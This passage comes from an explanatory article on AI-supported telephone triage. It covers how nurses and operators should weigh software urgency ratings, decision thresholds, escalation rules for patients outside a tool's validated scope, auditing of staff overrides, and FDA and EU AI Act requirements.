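| Still wrong if nurses assess unfamiliar callers from scratch, with 10% errors | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The check leaves 33 errors, and 24 of them affect the unfamiliar tenth of callers. Those 24 would remain even if the nurses were careful enough to catch every error on familiar callers. Knowing which 100 callers to assess from scratch would reduce the total from 33 to 19. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever errors are concentrated in cases that staff cannot recognise, because telling nurses to be more vigilant does little to reduce those errors.

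Individual nurses also cannot easily tell when a tool is failing. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial sepsis-warning model before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population. Clinicians had many chances to disagree with single alerts, but the hospitals kept using the model.

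The ability to catch errors may also fade. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in patients could explain the drop. Triage nurses could gain or lose skill, depending on what the AI does. An agent that handles administrative calls leaves them more time with ill people, but one that also conducts the interview gives them less practice at asking questions.

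Sometimes a nurse can tell that a caller is unusual, since she may hear a rare diagnosis or find that the summary does not match what the caller is telling her. In other cases only the service has the information. *Reimagine Care Pitches a "Travel Desk" for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) describes a company that combines AI-supported triage with oncology nurses. Its partnership with a large Texas practice has grown to include people receiving CAR T-cell therapy, in which a laboratory alters a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. The treatment has its own dangerous side effects, so results from patients on ordinary chemotherapy may not apply. A nurse cannot tell from one patient's summary whether anybody tested the software on people like him, but the service can find out before it lets the software assess them.

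## How to set a rule for deference, inside and outside the validated scope

Even when a service knows exactly which patients researchers tested its software on, operators may not know how much weight to give a recommendation. Two numbers largely determine this: how far the recommendation changes the chance that the caller is seriously ill, and how high that chance must be to justify urgent help. The service can work out both in advance, so operators don't have to do arithmetic during a call.

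### How far a recommendation should shift the estimate

The likelihood ratio of a result is the share of seriously ill callers who get it, divided by the share of other callers who get it. Multiplying the odds of serious illness before the result by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a reassuring result has a ratio well below 1.

In the Dutch study of chest pain, the script gave a low urgency to 27% of the seriously ill callers and 43% of the others, so the ratio for "low" was 0.27 / 0.43, or 0.63. About 14% of all callers were seriously ill, which means odds of 0.164. After a low result, the odds were

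0.164 × 0.63 = 0.103

or a risk of about 9%. The other results follow in the same way:

| Dutch chest pain calls | Ratio for "low" | Risk after "low" | Ratio for "high" | Risk after "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script alone | 0.63 | 9% | 1.28 | 17% |
| After overrides | 0.41 | 6% | 1.30 | 18% |

The script's urgency rating was weak evidence, whether it was high or low. Staff overrides made a low rating more reassuring and left a high rating about as informative as before.

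The ratio multiplies the caller's starting odds. The 61-year-old man with the tight chest started at about 20% because of his age and sex, so a low result would bring him down to about 14%, the average caller's risk before any questions. A 30-year-old caller starts below 1%, and a low result would reduce that further. These figures assume the script is equally informative at every age, which the study did not test.

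Outside the validated scope, nobody has measured either share, so the ratio is unknown. It may be close to 1, or even above 1 if the tool tends to underrate callers of that kind, in which case a low result would indicate higher risk. The operator should therefore keep their estimate close to the starting risk, which is often higher than usual, as it was for the woman who kept vomiting a week after brain surgery.

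How close depends on how likely the tool is to be useless for this caller. Suppose an AI tool rates 95% of seriously ill callers high and 80% of the others low, and 14% of callers are seriously ill. For some kinds of caller, its rating is unrelated to their condition, and it rates 69% of them low, the same share as for callers overall, whether or not they are seriously ill.

| Chance that the tool is useless for this caller | Ratio for "low" | Risk after "low" |
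|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0.23 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 7.6% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 14% |

A one-in-five chance that a caller is outside the tool's validated scope more than triples the risk that remains after a reassuring answer. The better the tool performs within that scope, the more an operator underestimates the risk by ignoring that chance.

### How high the risk must be

Call the cost of a needless urgent response *F* and the cost of a miss *M*. If the caller's risk is *p*, a high urgency has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and a low one an expected cost of *pM*. The high urgency is the better choice when

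*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

At the earlier weighting of 20 to 1, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The risk was 9% among callers the Dutch script rated low urgency, and 6% among those rated low after the overrides. At this weighting, a low rating from the script was not enough to justify low urgency for an average caller with chest pain. The standard that Manten and colleagues cited, 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per heart attack or similar case, would lower the threshold to between 2% and 4%.

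The script's advice separates callers at 9% risk from callers at 17%, so it changes the best decision only if the threshold for high urgency lies between those figures. That is the case when a miss is between about 5 and 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 5 times as bad, no average caller should get a high urgency, and if it is more than about 10 times as bad, every one should. So even when a caller is well inside the validated scope, these measurements can give the operator a reason not to defer.

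For the AI tool in the example, an operator can tolerate up to about a 29% chance that the tool is useless for the caller. Above that, the risk after a low rating exceeds the 5% threshold.

An emergency planner would object that this reasoning ends with every caller being treated as urgent. Among the 2,023 Dutch callers, it would have added about 815 urgent responses to find 76 more seriously ill people. At a weighting of 20 to 1, this is worth doing if the service has the staff. If it doesn't, *F* is no longer small, because a false alarm then mainly harms whoever has to wait. If each needless response has a one-in-ten chance of delaying help for somebody else as harmfully as a miss would, *F* is at least a tenth of *M*, and the threshold rises to 9%, almost exactly the risk in the script's low group.

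*F* can therefore change between a quiet day and a flu epidemic, so a service needs a threshold for each. A medical director should set both thresholds in advance and write them down. Investigators found no record of such a decision for NHS 111 callers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The less burdensome a step is, the lower the risk needed to justify it. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless urgent response, and a needless phone assessment by a clinician is a fifth as bad as that response, then a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless assessment. The operator should then ask for an assessment whenever the risk exceeds about 1%, provided the assessment would catch the problem.

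### Four policies for a caller outside the scope

Suppose a man who had CAR T-cell therapy ten days ago calls a cancer helpline about a headache. The helpline's software, tested only on people receiving ordinary chemotherapy, recommends self-care at home. The service could have told its operators to follow the software, to override it freely, to override it only to recommend more urgent care, or to escalate the call.

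The case for following the software fails here because the software has never been used to distinguish this treatment's side effects from harmless complaints. Following it does at least give similar callers similar answers, and Grove and Meehl would add that a rule with a strong record elsewhere may still outperform the operator, even after losing some accuracy. Both are fair reasons to follow the software when the new callers differ only slightly from the old ones.

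Free overriding lets a nurse use everything she knows about the treatment, but it allows downgrades as freely as upgrades. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an upgrade is worthwhile if more than one in 21 of the upgraded callers is seriously ill, and a downgrade is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 21 of the downgraded callers is. The Dutch upgrades for chest pain easily met this standard, since roughly one in six of those callers was seriously ill. The net downgrades for shortness of breath did not, at about one in ten. English clinicians who reassessed callers from scratch did much better, with about one very urgent patient for every 85 urgent ratings they removed. Downgrading can therefore be safe, but it has to meet a far stricter standard, and the English result depended on a second assessment.

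Letting staff raise the urgency but not lower it follows from that asymmetry, and it would protect the man with the headache if the nurse was worried. But every mistaken override would then set the urgency too high. Overrides raised the share of Dutch chest pain callers with a high urgency from 60% to 69%, and a service that raises urgency that much for every complaint will soon have too few ambulances for the people who need them. Staff who cannot lower a level openly may also steer the answers, as nurses on NHS Direct did.

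Escalation is the easiest option for the operator, who only has to notice that the software may not fit the call. It can fail when the clinician lacks the same fact, and it can suddenly overload the clinicians. Suppose ten clinicians take calls that last ten minutes on average. By the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and varying call lengths, the average wait is about 7 minutes when the clinicians are busy 90% of the time, about 17 minutes at 95%, and more than an hour and a half at 99%. Getting from 90% to 99% takes only a tenth more calls, so a rule that escalates slightly more calls can make waits dangerously long.

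A workable rule combines escalation with upgrades:

| Caller | Tool recommends high urgency | Tool recommends low urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scope, nothing unusual | Follow | Follow if the measured risk after "low" is under the threshold |
| Inside the scope, but the operator knows an important fact that the tool did not use | Follow | Upgrade, or escalate if unsure what the fact means |
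| Outside the scope | Follow, and let a clinician lower it | Escalate with a deadline, and upgrade if the deadline passes |

A sign of immediate danger comes before all of this and brings an ambulance without waiting for anyone.

The main safeguard, in the last cell, is that a low recommendation never becomes the final answer by default. If a clinician misses the deadline, the caller gets an urgent response, so a delay leads to a false alarm more often than to a death. The rule works only if callers outside the scope are fairly rare. If 50 of 1,000 daily callers are outside it and the tool rates half of them low, clinicians get 25 extra calls a day. If they miss a fifth of the deadlines, five people get an urgent response by default. If half of all callers are outside the scope, no instruction to operators will be enough, and the service needs a different tool.

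### Checking whether a caller is inside the scope

A written list of exclusions is the simplest check, and the service can apply it before the tool assesses anyone. FDA (2026), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, recommends in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* that makers state the intended users and patients, describe the data behind the software, and report how it performed in clinical studies. They should also name groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely. A service could turn those statements into a list such as this one for a cancer line:

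- treatments that the test data did not include
- an operation in the past month, or hospital instructions about warning signs
- age groups with too few patients in the tests
- a call in a language on which nobody has tested the tool
- a version of the software newer than the one in the published study

The last item would often exclude everyone, since NHS Pathways changes about every 12 weeks. A service can handle this by rerunning stored calls through each new version and reviewing those whose urgency changes. A list also covers only the exceptions somebody has thought of, so operators need a way to add to it during a call.

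Operators need warning signs they can observe, because feeling certain is no use as a test. England already tells its advisers to escalate after three "not sure" answers. Other signs from the cases are a repeat call, a caller who mentions a diagnosis the tool never asked about, an answer the operator had to adjust to fit the options, and two plausible main complaints that lead to different urgency levels. Operators can spot all of these without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

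Software can compare each caller's details with those in its test data and flag unusual combinations. The FDA recommends that decision-support software alert its user to missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. Such alerts would have been useful in Alkmaar, where researchers had to treat every unrecorded chest pain symptom as absent.

A flag of this kind has its own sensitivity and specificity. In the earlier example of 1,000 callers, 100 of them unfamiliar to the tool, the nurses' check left 33 errors, and assessing all the unfamiliar callers from scratch left 19. Suppose a flag picks out 70 of the 100 unfamiliar callers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 familiar ones. If the nurses assess every flagged caller from scratch and get a tenth of them wrong, about 31 errors remain. The flag catches most of the unfamiliar callers, but for the familiar callers it wrongly flags, the nurses' less accurate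 assessments replace good recommendations from the tool. Nurses could avoid some of that loss by making their own assessment first and then looking at the tool's.

Staff may also ignore a flag. The Swedish dispatchers largely ignored the colours that showed the software's confidence in its ranking. A flag that changes the required procedure, for example by sending the call to a clinician, does not depend on staff noticing a colour.

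Comparing inputs can't reveal a fact that was never entered. If the software has no question about hospital instructions, the inputs for a patient who has been ignoring them will look ordinary. The list and the operator's questions have to cover facts that the software doesn't collect.

### Which operators have earned more freedom

Experienced operators often want more freedom to override the script than beginners do, and many services would agree. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when expert intuition deserves such trust. Kahneman had studied its errors and Klein had studied its successes among firefighters and others, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only where the situation offers reliable cues and people get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

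Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. A training programme then taught the cues to new nurses. When a nurse makes a good override, triage lines could likewise find out what the nurse heard and add it to the script or the training.

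Telephone triage has some reliable cues, such as a caller who can't finish a sentence, but nurses get poor feedback. A nurse who tells someone to stay at home rarely learns what happened next, and may take silence as proof that she was right. Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician seemed to be good at predicting typhoid, but his predictions came true because he infected patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands.

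Kahneman and Klein also argue that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that expertise is usually patchy. They cite a review by James Shanteau that listed professions with and without expertise. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks and not at others. A triage nurse may be excellent at hearing breathlessness but no better than the script at judging chest pain, so a service should grant freedom to depart from the script by type of complaint, not by job title or years of experience.

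Klein's work also offers some support for escalation, because experts can often recognise that a case fits no familiar pattern even when they have no reliable intuition about the answer. But Kahneman and Klein warn that people without expertise don't realise when they don't know the answer, so lay advisers need the explicit warning signs more than nurses do.

Shanteau listed court judges among the poor performers. A later study of bail decisions, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), shows how to audit people who override software. It examined 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override either recommendation.

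A strict judge will see fewer released defendants reoffend than a lenient one, even if she is no better at predicting who will reoffend. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 85% the algorithm rated lowest risk.

This required knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, and the behavior of defendants whose judges released nearly everyone showed how the whole group would behave if released. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% and repeated the calculation at different risk scores.

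About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than releasing the same number of people at random (standard error 14 percentage points). On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

The difference between good and bad judges persisted. A judge who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did 0.69 points worse, on average, in the second half. Neither years of experience nor how often a judge overrode the algorithm predicted who was good. Both groups used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference seems to lie in how they used other information. The weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a serious violent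 offence while on release. A nurse who has just heard about a missed heart attack could react similarly to the next few callers with chest pain.

The method behind the 90% figure applies to nurses, but the figure itself does not. The Dutch chest pain script was weak, and the nurses who overrode it clearly did better than chance. If an operator rates 69% of callers urgent, a triage line should compare her choices with the 69% the tool ranks most urgent, so that she does not seem skilled merely for being cautious. It should also compare raised calls with accepted calls that had the same complaint and recommended level, which the London study did not do. It should store the original answers and every later change, so that auditors can detect steering.

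Judging one nurse's overrides takes many calls. If one in six of the chest pain callers she upgrades is seriously ill, compared with one in eleven in the script's low group, she needs about 150 upgrades for an 80% chance of showing that she does better than picking at random from that group. At the Dutch rate of overriding, that means more than 1,300 chest pain calls. Showing that her downgrades are safe is also slow. Even if none of the callers she downgrades is seriously ill, it takes 62 downgrades to be 95% confident that the true rate of serious illness is below one in 21.

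Angelova and colleagues had the same difficulty and warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show how each one performs. A service should therefore start by estimating performance for groups, such as all nurses who override the script for breathlessness, and pull each nurse's estimate towards the group average until she has handled enough calls. It can let every operator upgrade or escalate calls from the first day, but should wait for results before allowing downgrades.

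### What American and European rules require

American law exempts some decision-support software from the rules on medical devices, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's interpretation is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to do this. FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Its examples of software still regulated as a device include an alert for stroke or sepsis and an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. A tool that tells a nurse how soon a caller with chest pain needs help would very probably count as a device too.

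Software that makes recommendations directly to patients also falls outside the exemption. FDA defines health professionals as people with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, so a tool for untrained advisers seems to fall outside it too. The guidance is not binding. It explains how software can qualify for the exemption, including by stating the intended use and showing missing inputs, but it does not cover when a triage line's nurses should defer.

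The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances or triage emergency patients. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A rule that required operators to accept every recommendation, and allowed nobody to overturn one, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

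These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's own high-risk list, which includes emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley also gives a date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, so a publicly run triage line would need to check which deadline applies to it. The amendment weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI.

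The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a clinician reviews its output. Appointment tools are exempt, but if one module of a larger system performs a high-risk task, the whole system counts as high-risk. The rules could therefore cover the whole of a voice agent that books appointments and also sorts emergency callers by urgency.

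The classification depends on the maker's intended purpose, which is different from the validated scope. A maker can intend its software for all adults after testing it on a few hundred people in one city. Services still have a legal reason to respect the stated purpose, since Osborne Clarke notes that an organisation that changes it may take on the developer's obligations. For example, a cancer centre that extended a high-risk tool from chemotherapy to CAR T-cell therapy, against the maker's instructions, might have to produce the evidence of safety itself.
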